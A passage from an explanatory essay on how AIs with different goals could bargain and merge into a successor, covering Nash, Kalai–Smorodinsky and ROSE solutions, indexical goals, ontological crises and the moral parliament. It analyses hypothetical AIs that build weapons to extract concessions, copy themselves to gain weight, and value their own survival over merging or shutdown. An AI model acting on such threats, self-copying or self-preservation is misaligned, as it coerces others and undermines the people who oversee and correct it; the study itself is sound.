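Here m₁ is the most party 1 could get without pushing party 2 below its disagreement point, and m₂ is defined the same way for party 2. With the new factory, each AI gets 7.4. But under this rule, removing an option the AIs wouldn't have used can change the solution. If they have only the three original options and the all-staples option becomes unavailable, the solution moves from (7, 7) to (7.7, 5.4).

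### Why a better fallback buys weight

With all three original options and a disagreement point of (0, 0), both solutions select the compromise. The next table shows what happens as the paperclip AI's fallback improves while the staple AI's remains 0.

| Paperclip AI's fallback | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | Paperclip AI's weight from Nash's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (7, 7) | (7, 7) | 0.50 |
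| 3 | (7, 7) | (7.6, 5.7) | 0.64 |
| 6 | (8, 4.7) | (8.2, 4.1) | 0.70 |
| 8 | (9, 2.3) | (9, 2.3) | 0.70 |

As with Garrabrant's geometric mean, a party that gains less gets a larger weight. When the fallback is 6, the paperclip AI gains only 2, while the staple AI gains 4.7. The paperclip AI therefore loses less if the talks fail and can hold out more easily.

At a fallback of 6, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both imply weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but they select different points. Those weights leave a tie, so the parties also have to specify the lottery. The compromise has a probability of 67% under Nash and 59% under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

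The paperclip AI would argue for the second rule and the staple AI for the first. Nalebuff (2019) expects the same behaviour in real negotiations. Negotiators can judge a deal by what each side gains or by what it gives up relative to its ideal, and when the two measures lead to different results, each side picks the one that favours it.

The mutual worth bargaining solution, described in *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, combines scaling with a disagreement point. It divides each party's utility function by how much that party would gain in moving from the default to full control. If the default is (6, 0), full control is worth 4 more to the paperclip AI and 10 more to the staple AI. Making only paperclips then scores 4/4 + 0/10 = 1, while the compromise scores 1/4 + 7/10 = 0.95. The successor would therefore make only paperclips, and the staple AI would gain nothing from merging.

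An outside option can limit the possible agreements without being the disagreement point, from which the parties measure their gains. Ray and Vohra (2024) treat outside options this way in their solution for groups in which some members could leave and form a coalition. If the two AIs used this solution, a third AI's offer worth 6 to the paperclip AI would have no effect on the compromise, which already gives that AI 7. The offer would matter only if it were worth more than 7.

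### How threats pay

A party can also gain by making the other's fallback worse. Suppose the disagreement point is (6, 4), and the paperclip AI builds a weapon that would reduce the staple AI's fallback from 4 to 0. The Nash solution moves from (7.1, 6.7) to (8, 4.7), even though the paperclip AI never uses the weapon.

The incentive is easiest to measure when the parties can transfer something both value equally at the margin, such as energy. Kalai and Kalai (2011) proposed the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, for this case. The parties carry out the plan with the highest total payoff and split that total equally. If one party could secure a lead in a contest where each tries to maximize its own payoff minus the other's, the other party then gives it half of that lead.

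Suppose the staple AI runs a factory and the paperclip AI can only offer it energy. Measured in energy, the staple AI's possible actions have these values:

| Staple AI's action | Worth to the staple AI | Worth to the paperclip AI |
|---|---|---|
| Its favourite plan | 40 | 10 |
| Joint plan | 30 | 60 |
| Attack | 35 | −65 |

Without the attack, the staple AI's largest lead is 40 − 10 = 30. The joint plan yields 90 in total, so the coco value gives the staple AI 45 + 15 = 60 and the paperclip AI 30. If the staple AI can attack, its largest lead is 100, so it gets 45 + 50 = 95 and the paperclip AI gets −5. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* points out that, in general, a party that acquires a way to do $1,000 of harm at no cost to itself can demand $500 for not using it.

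Diffractor connects the coco value to the Nash solution by treating the weights at a point on the frontier as exchange rates for an imaginary currency. We convert each party's utility into this currency, calculate the coco value and convert back. The point is an equilibrium if the result is the same point we started from. In a pure bargaining problem, the Nash solution is such a point. For example, at (8, 4.67) the paperclip AI gains 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 units of the currency over its fallback of 6, and the staple AI gains 0.3 × 4.67 = 1.4 units over its fallback of 0. Harsanyi found the same general solution in 1963. Because this solution includes the coco value, it also rewards threats.

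One remedy is to use a fallback in which each party makes its own best response if the talks fail, rather than choosing an action to hurt the other. There can be many such fallbacks, however, and the parties would have to agree on one. A commenter also objected that agents can commit to any policy, including carrying out a threat, so the other side can't dismiss the threat as a bluff.

### The ROSE value

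Diffractor's next proposal was the ROSE value, which stands for random-order surplus extraction. For two parties that can pay each other, it works as follows:

1. A coin decides which party has the initiative. That party commits to a strategy and assumes the other will respond selfishly.
2. It pays the other just enough to choose the response with the highest total payoff instead, and keeps the rest. It picks the strategy that makes its own share as large as possible.
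3. The other party offers to guarantee it that share if both switch to the best joint plan. The other party keeps whatever remains.
4. Each party's ROSE value is its average payoff over the two results of the coin toss.

Party 1 gets ½(M + S₁ − S₂), where M is the highest possible total and S₁ and S₂ are what each party could extract by going first. In the factory example, the staple AI can always get 40 from its favourite plan, so the paperclip AI can extract 90 − 40 = 50. The staple AI can extract 40. The ROSE value gives them these amounts with or without the attack.

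Diffractor proved that when one party can do nothing but pay, this is the only threat-resistant solution that meets a few simple conditions. It may not seem fair, since the staple AI gets no more than it could have had alone. One reader asked how an honest baker could profit if a customer had to pay only a cent for bread the baker would otherwise throw away. To profit, the baker would have to agree on a price before baking.

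Without payments, ROSE again uses the weights as exchange rates, but it equalizes what the parties give up. A ROSE point satisfies

w₁(m₁ − u₁) = w₂(m₂ − u₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights at that point. The disagreement point matters only through m₁ and m₂, which limit what each party can demand. The next table applies the three rules to the original options as the staple AI's fallback gets worse. A utility of −10 means an outcome as far below all paperclips, in the staple AI's view, as all staples is above it.

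| Disagreement point | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4) | (7.1, 6.7) | (7.4, 6.1) | (7.6, 5.7) |
| (6, 0) | (8, 4.7) | (8.2, 4.1) | (8.4, 3.7) |
| (6, −10) | (10, 0) | (8.9, 2.6) | (8.4, 3.7) |

Under ROSE, the paperclip AI still benefits from reducing the staple AI's fallback from 4 to 0, because it can then demand everything. Reducing the fallback below 0 has no further effect under ROSE, but under Nash's rule it leaves the staple AI with nothing.

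ROSE can also select several points. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the compromise is a ROSE point, but so are (7.9, 5) and (5, 7.9), and each AI would prefer a different one. Diffractor suggests another round of bargaining to choose among them. A reader replied that a stubborn party could threaten to destroy everything over the small difference that remained. Diffractor has not proved that every game has a ROSE equilibrium when the parties can't make payments.

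The protection against threats covers only harm that a party can inflict regardless of what the other does. A party can still gain from conditional threats, such as threatening to sabotage every plan except those that favour it. Its gain is proportional to what the threat wins for it, not to how much damage it could do. If both parties become very good at making such threats, the result approaches a coin toss over who gets their way.

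### Who does well under each rule

Weak parties do best under equal weights on a common scale, if the strong party accepts them. A strong party will accept the terms set by the bargaining rules, but only because those terms reflect its strength. ROSE limits the damage from extreme threats, but it gives the staple AI less than the other two rules do when the disagreement point is (6, 0).

A party with an easily met goal raises a different problem. Suppose one AI's utility equals its share of the universe. The other AI's utility rises steadily to 1 as its share grows to a tenth, then stays at 1. Without a deal, both get a utility of 0.

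| Rule | First AI's utility | Second AI's utility | Second AI's share of the universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range normalization, equal weights | 0.90 | 1.00 | 10% |
| Nash | 0.90 | 1.00 | 10% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.91 | 0.91 | 9.1% |
| ROSE | 0.95 | 0.50 | 5% |

Equal weights and the Nash solution satisfy the modest AI completely and give the other AI nine times as much of the universe. This seems fair if we compare how fully each AI achieves its goal, but not if the two have equal claims to resources. The other two rules are harder to defend here by either standard. The ROSE figures are for the only ROSE point at which both weights are positive. At that point, the modest AI loses half of what it wants for the other to gain 0.05.

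The parties must also decide who counts as a party. Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the paperclip AI makes copies of itself, all of which want paperclips and don't care who makes them. If every copy counts separately, Nash's rule includes the paperclip AI's gain in the product once for each copy. In the three-option case, two copies don't change the result, but four move it to (8, 4.7), the same result as improving the paperclip AI's fallback from 0 to 6. Copying has an even larger effect under equal weights, where three copies have a combined weight of 0.75 and the successor makes only paperclips. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution stays at the compromise however many copies there are, because it equalizes the fraction of the maximum gain that each party gets, and that fraction is the same for every copy.

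This protection disappears if each copy wants resources for itself. When three parties divide something they all value in proportion to their share, any rule that treats identical parties alike gives each a third, so an AI that splits in two gets two-thirds in total. The parties could prevent this by fixing the list of parties before anyone can make copies, or by giving each original AI one share to divide among its copies.

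Giving each party equal weight can also discourage merging. If three AIs would each get a third of the weight, two that merge first and then negotiate as one party may get only half between them instead of two-thirds. They would do better to wait until all three can merge, or to insist that their successor still counts as two parties.

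## Goals about oneself and goals stated in different world models

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parties and the successor rank the same set of outcomes. The paperclip AI and the staple AI meet this assumption easily, because each can rate any universe by counting the objects it wants. Goals are harder to add up when they refer to the agent that holds them, include that agent's own survival, or use concepts that the other party's model of the world doesn't contain.

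### One formula, two utility functions

An indexical goal refers to the agent who holds it, as in "that I receive reward". *Two agents can have the same source code* (Skalse, 2018) considers two copies of an agent that wants to gain resources. The copies run the same program, but in a shared environment each tries to get the resources for itself. Skalse defines utility functions over states of the world, so the two copies have different utility functions.

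The AI safety researcher Robert Miles explained in a comment that "maximise the resources that I have control over" doesn't assign a number to any world state until we know who "I" is. Naming the copies solves this. Let r₁(x) and r₂(x) be the rewards that copy 1 and copy 2 receive in state x. The shared formula "my reward in x" then becomes u₁(x) = r₁(x) for copy 1 and u₂(x) = r₂(x) for copy 2. Both functions cover the same states, so a successor can maximize

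w₁r₁(x) + w₂r₂(x)

Another commenter, Chris van Merwijk, thought agents don't need explicit self-reference to differ in this way, because two identical worms in different places would already have different utility functions. A third participant replied that, by Skalse's definition, such agents could have the same utility function and just take different actions. For example, two copies of the paperclip AI in different galaxies would build different factories, but they rank every universe the same way and so have nothing to bargain over.

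### Merging before or after the copies separate

A comment on Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* gives an example in which timing matters. An agent is about to be copied, and one of the copies, copy 1, will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy.

| Option | Copy 1 gets | Copy 2 gets | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
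| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Before the copying, a selfish agent that thinks it is equally likely to become either copy expects 0.5 from A and 1 from B, so it prefers B. Once it knows that it is copy 1, it prefers A. It therefore has a reason to change its goal before the copying. In a comment on Skalse's post, cousin_it argued that a very smart agent would do this as soon as it started running, by adopting a weighted sum of all the copies' selfish utilities. Each copy's weight would be the agent's prior probability of being that copy.

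After the copying, copy 1 would no longer accept this deal, because it can get 1 by choosing A, and any lottery that includes B gives it less. It would accept a successor only if copy 1's weight were at least 2/3 and the successor chose A, and then copy 2 would gain nothing from the merge. Copy 2 could still get copy 1 to agree by handing over more than 1 of its 2 units, if pleasure or something that produces it is transferable.

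Skalse replied that any agents with different preferences have a reason to cooperate if enforcing a deal takes fewer resources than conflict, so the same argument would suggest that very intelligent agents with different utility functions are rare. Cousin_it thought copies were a much simpler case, because they reason identically until they observe something different. Van Merwijk objected that an agent may not know it has copies, may need an external device to reprogram itself, or may need a different architecture to hold the new goal. Cousin_it answered that the argument was mostly about idealized updateless agents. The argument does not apply to the paperclip AI and the staple AI, since they never shared a point of view from which each might have turned out to be the other.

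### What "me" refers to after the merge

Dai describes three ways to design a selfish agent:

- Its utility function depends on what it perceives. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter that maximizes the reward it receives, works this way.
- Its utility function is about the world and never changes, and it includes a detailed description of the agent.
- It starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

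A successor can most easily take over a goal of the second kind, because the description refers to the same individual whoever reads it. One of Dai's readers noted that an agent can pursue another individual's welfare without inconsistency. A successor could therefore serve a selfish party without being that party.

An agent can also refer to itself by pointing, without a description. The same discussion compares this to a file offset, a number that tells a computer where to find some data. The number still leads to the same data if we move the whole computer, but it leads to something else if we copy only the number to a computer with different files. Similarly, if the parties copy the words "reward for me" into a successor, "me" will refer to the successor, so they should first replace "me" with a name or description.

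Some agents could not identify themselves in their own world models. AIXI, for example, represents every possible world as a computer program, but no program can compute what AIXI does, so it can't find itself in any of them. An outside designer could still specify which reward channel belongs to AIXI.

Even a name can become ambiguous if both copies shut down after the merge. The successor could interpret "copy 1's reward" in several ways:

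- It is the number stored where copy 1 used to receive its reward. The successor can set this to the maximum forever, although no agent is left to receive it.
- It is the reward of a running instance of copy 1's program. The successor then has to keep one running.
- It is the reward of whatever continues copy 1. If the successor continues both copies, r₁ and r₂ become the same function. The weights no longer matter, and the successor can satisfy both parties by rewarding itself.

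While copy 1 was running, all of these gave the same answer, so copy 1 never needed a goal that distinguished between them. The parties have to choose one before they merge, and the choice determines what the successor does with everything they own.

They might also ask whether to keep their selfish goals at all. Dai expects an AI of the third kind to freeze its current values by turning itself into the second kind. A human might instead decide that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and try to undo it. Restoring the values they had before their first observation would remove the selfishness completely. Two copies that did this would want the same thing, whereas copies that froze their values would be rivals and have to bargain. Dai reached no conclusion about which choice is right.

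### When the handover is itself a loss

The paperclip AI doesn't care who makes the paperclips, so it has no reason to object to being replaced if its successor makes enough of them. Other agents may want to keep existing. A weighted sum of utility functions can include this wish, because whether a particular agent exists is a fact about the world.

Suppose the paperclip AI gets k extra utility if it survives. As before, it has an even chance of winning a war that gives the winner an outcome worth 8 and the loser nothing, but the war now also destroys the loser. Its expected utility from fighting is 4 + k/2. If it merges, it shuts down but gets the compromise, which is worth 7, so it prefers merging if k is below 6. If k is between 6 and 12, the staple AI could compensate it with more paperclips. If k is above 12, even a universe made entirely of paperclips would not be enough.

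Compensation fails at a lower k if both AIs want to survive. If k is above 6 for each, both need more than 7 from a successor that shuts them down, and no point on the frontier gives both that much. An AI that refused to risk its existence for any gain, however small the risk, would violate the continuity axiom, and no number of paperclips could compensate it.

The parties can avoid much of this loss if the successor keeps each of them running on a small share of its resources. Each then gets almost 7 + k, which is better than war for any k. But this doesn't help an AI that wants to be the one who acts. If both want that, they could toss a coin to decide which one stays in charge and has to carry out the compromise. Each would expect 7 + k/2, which is also better than war. However, the winner would keep its old goal and have all the power, so the parties would again face the enforcement problem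 that merging was supposed to solve. A contract that leaves each AI in charge of its own territory may suit such agents better, if they can enforce it.

Whether an agent counts a merge as the end of its existence depends on what it thinks survival requires. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Dai imagines an organization that can no longer afford to run all its copies of a person. It can keep one running or take a fair gamble, at 99:1 odds, that saves all of them if it wins and none if it loses. Dai prefers to keep one, on the intuition that destroying extra identical copies loses little as long as one lives on. An agent with this intuition would hardly mind merging with an identical copy of itself, since the successor could be the same as both. If the other party has different goals, the successor will be identical to neither, so this intuition doesn't reassure the agent.

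A duty that refers to the agent and its successors can also block a merge. Dai noted in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that an AI designed to let a human shut down itself and its successors seemingly could not merge with an AI that lacks this design.

All of this matters only if AIs have self-regarding goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that they don't value survival, or growth at the expense of others. Living things have to take in resources to maintain themselves, and their values evolved from this need, which AI doesn't have. This is a good reason not to assume that AIs share animals' survival instinct. But an AI could acquire a similar preference from human texts or from its designers, and one that wants reward for itself already has a reason to survive to receive it. The paper also argues that values are too complex and implicit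 for any mathematically defined utility function to capture. If it is right on both points, the parties would be easier to replace, but they would have no utility functions to put into a weighted sum.

### Carrying a goal into a new world model

Parties that don't care about themselves may still describe the world differently. Two AIs might not even have the same list of possible outcomes, whereas economists who study differing beliefs usually assume that everyone shares one list and disagrees only about the probabilities.

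The closest existing work is about a single agent that changes its ontology, which is its model of what the world consists of. De Blanc (2011) explains in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that an agent whose goal is defined in one ontology faces a crisis when it adopts another. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might try to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it no longer has a way to rate the states it is considering.

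De Blanc's proposal is to translate each new state into old ones. Let φ(t | s) be the probability that new state s corresponds to old state t. The new utility function is then

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U_old(t)

To choose φ, de Blanc also uses a second map, φ⁻¹, from the old states to the new ones. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back, the result should match what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict similar sensor readings. A program searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

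De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right end. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best result from ten runs maps the cells as follows. The last row applies the same map to an agent that had wanted to stand in the third cell.

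| Cell in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponding old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 3 | 4 |
| New utility if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New utility if the goal was the third cell | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted the right end still wants it, as one would hope. The other agent's result is more debatable. In the old corridor, the third cell was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. These are now different cells, and the map gives full value to the one near the right end and half to the one two steps from the left. The agent's original goal doesn't determine which cell it meant, just as "reward for me" doesn't determine what should happen once "me" has shut down.

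The map also loses information. De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true at the ends of the corridor, but the new middle cell maps back to itself only 28% of the time.

To merge, the parties could translate both utility functions into the successor's model and add them there. The choice of translation would affect how much influence each party has. Suppose the staple AI rates one old state at 10 and another at 0, and each of two new states corresponds to either old state with 50% probability. Both new states are worth 5 to the staple AI, so it has no influence on the choice between them, whatever its weight. The search also found several local optima, and each party could argue for the one that favoured it.

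De Blanc presents the method as a starting point. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, which may not be true of two AIs with different bodies.

An agent could avoid an ontological crisis by caring only about its perceptions, as AIXI does, because these don't change when its model of the world does. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers want an agent to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. This solution would also work poorly for a merge, because a goal about one's own perceptions is indexical and the successor will have its own perceptions.

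### Two world models in one successor

Critch and Russell avoid much of this problem because they don't require the parties to share a list of outcomes. They write each party's view of the successor's task as a separate decision problem, with its own states, probabilities and utility function over sequences of those states. The two problems are compatible if they have the same possible actions, possible observations and number of time steps.

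The states in one party's model could therefore be arrangements of atoms, while those in the other's could be quantum states. Each party rates every policy using its own model, and the successor takes a weighted sum of these ratings without translating atoms into quantum states. The parties need to share only the set of policies they rate.

The parties still need a common description of the successor's observations. If the successor has a camera, each party's model has to assign a probability to every possible sequence of images. An AI that thinks only in terms of factories and steel would have to extend its model down to individual pixels.

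A party with an outdated model also loses influence, because the shifting-weights formula reduces the weight of whoever predicts badly. Suppose the parties start with equal weights, and the successor takes ten measurements of some quantum effect. If the quantum party gave each result a probability of 0.8 and the classical party gave it 0.5, the ratio of their weights becomes (0.8/0.5)¹⁰, or about 110, which leaves the classical party with less than 1% of the total. This happens even if the classical party's goal would make sense in the better model.

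The classical party could protect itself by translating its goal before the merge. De Blanc suggests that a programmer could specify a utility function in one ontology and have it translated automatically into many others before switching the agent on. The party could then include all those models in its decision problem. As evidence came in, it would shift its beliefs towards the better models and keep more of its weight. The formalism lets each party translate its goal without the other's agreement, but doesn't specify how.

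The formula also can't help with a discovery that neither party anticipated. If the successor finds that the world is made of something that appears in neither party's states, the formula can only shift weight towards the party whose model predicted the observations less badly. To pursue either goal, the successor would still need a way to translate it into the new terms, which nobody gave it.

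## The moral parliament: bargaining between values in one mind

Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right faces a problem similar to that of two AIs with different goals. They still have to act when the theories disagree. Some philosophers treat the theories as parties that bargain over the person's decisions. Each theory's influence depends on the person's credence in it, which is the probability they assign to it being right.

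### Delegates for each theory

In *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post about joint work with Toby Ord, Bostrom (2009) proposed that a person unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain for support on different issues and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. For example, someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism would live mostly for themselves, but might donate part of their income to research on existential risks. The utilitarian delegates would win this concession by giving up influence on issues that matter less to them. Bostrom called the model a metaphor and didn't think it was exactly correct.

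Under ordinary majority voting, a theory with 51% of the delegates would never need to bargain. Bostrom's delegates therefore act as if each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. The parliament actually always chooses the option with the most votes, without the delegates knowing, so that an option with fewer votes can't win by chance.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, use the name proportional-chances voting for the rule that delegates believe they are voting under. It resembles the random ballot that Ngo suggested for coalitions of agents, except that the delegates negotiate first. Newberry and Ord favor it because it prevents a majority from shutting out a minority and gives even a large majority a reason to offer concessions, since every vote for an option the majority dislikes makes that option more likely.

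In their main example, Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams, or lentil curry.

| Theory | Kira's credence | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Pork pie |
| The welfare of pigs matters too, but not that of clams | 30% | Linguine |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10% | Curry |
| Eating pork is forbidden | 20% | Linguine or curry |

Kira orders the pork pie if she follows the theory she finds most likely, and the linguine if she picks the option most likely to be permissible, since it has a 50% chance of being so. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, because no delegate would strongly object to it, though they admit the example doesn't contain enough detail for a formal answer.

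A deal that benefits both sides under the lottery can hurt one of them under the hidden majority rule. Suppose two theories value three options at (10, 0), (7, 7) and (0, 10), like the paperclip AI and the staple AI, and the person has 80% credence in the first theory. Without a deal, the delegates expect the lottery to give their theories 8 and 2. If they agree to cast 60% of the votes for the compromise and 40% for the first theory's favourite, they expect 8.2 and 4.2, so both sides gain. But the compromise then has the most votes and is certain to be chosen, which gives the first theory 7 instead of the 8 its delegates expected without a deal.

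### Credences as weights

The most popular alternative is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. An action's choiceworthiness under a theory is a number that represents how strongly the theory favours it. For each action, the person multiplies each theory's number by their credence in that theory and adds up the results, then chooses the action with the highest total. This is a weighted sum like Harsanyi's, with credences as the weights.

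Supporters of maximizing expected value argue that we should do so under moral uncertainty, just as we do under uncertainty about facts. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, object that a gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, but moral theories, like the parties to a merge, may have no common scale.

Newberry and Ord also argue that a weighted sum rarely selects compromises. Some of these compromises fall below the straight line between the two theories' favourite options. Delegates that maximize expected utility would prefer a lottery between those options, so the parliament has an advantage only for compromises above the line.

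### Nash bargaining between theories

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) replaces the vote with the Nash bargaining solution. Each theory has a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, and the person can choose any available option or a lottery over several. They choose the one that maximizes Garrabrant's geometric mean of the theories' utilities, with the credences as exponents and each theory's utility set to zero at the disagreement point. Splitting the credence in a theory between two identical versions of it doesn't change the result, because the two exponents add up to the original one.

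One of their examples has the same shape as the paperclip and staple case. The Nash rule with a disagreement point of (0, 0) and a weighted sum on the same scales both choose the compromise whenever the credence in the first theory is between 30% and 70%. At 80%, the weighted sum chooses the first theory's favourite, while the Nash rule chooses a lottery worth 8 to the first theory and 4.7 to the second.

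The rules differ more when someone has several decisions to make. Suppose Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give a million dollars either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Each pair of utilities below lists the utilitarian one first.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
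| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

The donation matters most under utilitarianism, and the killing matters most under common-sense morality. If Jenny makes both decisions together, the worst result for each theory on the frontier is −10, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use (−10, −10) as the disagreement point. The Nash rule selects reducing extinction risk and letting two die, which gives each theory a gain of 19.

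If Jenny makes the decisions separately, the two theories prefer different options in each. Under the Nash rule, she tosses a fair coin for each decision, even if it matters little to one of the theories. All four combinations are equally likely, so each theory's expected value is (10 + 9 − 9 − 10)/4 = 0, although both could have had 9.

If Jenny maximizes a weighted sum on these scales, either way she reduces extinction risk and lets two die, because each choice gains 19 for one theory and loses 1 for the other. This works only if she keeps the same scales for both decisions.

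Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious problem for the Nash rule, since nobody can plan every decision of their life at once. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options are the plans they can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily decide on a plan that covers both choices. Their reply doesn't help if she makes the first choice without expecting the second.

In one example, James is dividing a budget between fighting poverty and helping animals, and each of his two theories values its own cause in proportion to the money spent. As with Ngo's cake, a weighted sum gives everything to one cause unless there is a tie. The Nash rule splits the budget in proportion to James's credences if the disagreement point is the worst result for each theory. This seems to favour the Nash rule, since many donors would prefer to split the money. But the rule ranks the split no higher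 than a lottery for the whole budget in which each cause's chance of winning equals James's credence in its theory, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that these donors would be indifferent between the two.

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged the Nash rule inferior to at least one version of the weighted sum. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they considered it an open question which was better.

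### Inventing a disagreement point

Two AIs can estimate what would happen if their talks failed. Moral theories don't really negotiate, so someone has to choose a disagreement point for them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several:

- the worst result for each theory, either among all available options or only among those on the frontier
- a lottery in which each theory's favourite option has a probability equal to the person's credence in that theory
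- something set independently, such as doing nothing.

The choice can change what the person should do. In another of their examples, Abdullah has to choose between grant applications. One of his theories counts the welfare of all sentient animals, and the other counts only human welfare.

| Application | All animals | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
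| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose his credences are equal and the disagreement point is the worst available result for each theory. Without the rat experiments, that point is (10, 0), and the Nash rule selects the disease project. Including them moves the point to (−50, 0). The product of the gains is then 60 × 10 = 600 for cash transfers and 65 × 9 = 585 for the disease project, so Abdullah should fund the cash transfers. The rat experiments change the decision even though neither theory recommends them, and the change is worse for the theory under which they score lowest.

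A weighted sum with range normalization over all four options changes in the same way. Both rules can avoid the problem if they are applied only to options on the frontier.

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a moral marketplace, which assigns each theory a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in it. The disagreement point is the outcome if the person uses each share as its theory recommends. They then apply the Nash rule with equal exponents, because the credences have already determined the shares.

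In one case, Jane is torn between total utilitarianism, which wants her to fund fertility treatment, and anti-natalism, which wants her to fund contraception. Both theories also see some value in preventing malaria. If f, c and m are the fractions of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, the theories value her donations at

u₁ = 10f − 10c + 3m

u₂ = −10f + 10c + 3m

With equal credences, half the money would go to each theory's own cause. The effects would cancel out, leaving a value of 0 on both theories. Giving everything to malaria prevention is the Nash solution, with a value of 3 on both theories. If Jane's credence in utilitarianism were 70%, the marketplace would put about 34% into fertility and 66% into malaria prevention. Maximizing a weighted sum on the same scales would put everything into fertility.

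The marketplace works less well for choices that Jane can't divide. She could hold a lottery among the theories instead, but then a 10% credence in a theory that favours pushing a man in front of a trolley would mean a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. Their alternative is to let the theories bargain as if the lottery were real, then take the most likely result, as Bostrom's parliament does.

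### Low credence and very high stakes

A rule is fanatical if a theory with a tiny credence can control decisions because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Suppose someone is almost sure that insects can't suffer but knows that about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If they maximize a weighted sum, they may have to devote nearly all their time and money to insects.

The Nash rule offers some protection. Since rescaling a theory's utilities doesn't change the result, a theory gains nothing by describing everything as more important. But the rule can still be fanatical with some disagreement points. Suppose theory 1 prefers option a, theory 2 prefers option b, and there are no other options except lotteries between them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the Nash rule chooses b outright if

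p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(a) − u₁(b)) / (u₁(b) − d₁)] · [(u₂(b) − d₂) / (u₂(b) − u₂(a))]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the credences, and d₁ and d₂ are the theories' utilities at the disagreement point.

For example, suppose a person has 99% credence in theory 1 and 1% in theory 2. Theory 1 values a at 1 and b at 0, and theory 2 does the reverse. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the Nash rule gives b a 1% chance. With a disagreement point of (−200, 0), the left side is about 0.010 and the right side is 0.005, so the person chooses b with certainty, despite having only 1% credence in theory 2. This happens because theory 1 has so much to gain from any agreement that its bargaining position is very weak.

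Fanaticism is not obviously a mistake, and avoiding it has drawbacks. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that their parliament can choose A over B, B over C and C over A when it votes on one pair at a time. They suspect that almost any rule that avoids fanaticism must allow such cycles.

### What changing the rule does

Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets users compare these rules on the same inputs. Users choose worldviews, which combine a moral theory with an attitude to risk, and give each a number of delegates. The tool scores hypothetical charitable projects by how much they promote what each worldview values, then divides a budget among the projects.

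Researchers at Rethink Priorities modelled a parliament on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, people who look for the most effective ways to do good. About two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians. The parliament considered nine projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

| Rule | What the parliament funded |
|---|---|
| Follow the most likely worldview | Large-scale projects against catastrophes |
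| Maximize expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A mix of projects |
| Moral marketplace or Nash bargaining | The widest mix |

In another test, with equal numbers of delegates for every worldview, they multiplied the assumed scale of one project, a campaign to raise awareness of existential threats, by ten. The campaign had done badly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting, but after the change, the first two rules favoured it. Nash bargaining is still unaffected when all of a worldview's utilities are multiplied by the same number, but raising the value of one project changes how it compares with the others. The rule therefore offers no protection against an exaggerated estimate of what a project can achieve.

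These results show how much the rule matters, but they are weak evidence about which projects deserve money. Rethink Priorities picked default scales that produced intuitive rankings, and its researchers struggled to agree on the numbers.

### From theories to AIs

Jenny's two decisions have a close parallel in a merge. If the paperclip AI cares mostly about who gets the iron and the staple AI mostly about who gets the energy, they do better to bargain over both at once, or over complete policies for their successor, than to toss a coin for each. A successor may be able to plan much further ahead than Jenny can, but its designers still have to deal with decisions nobody foresaw.

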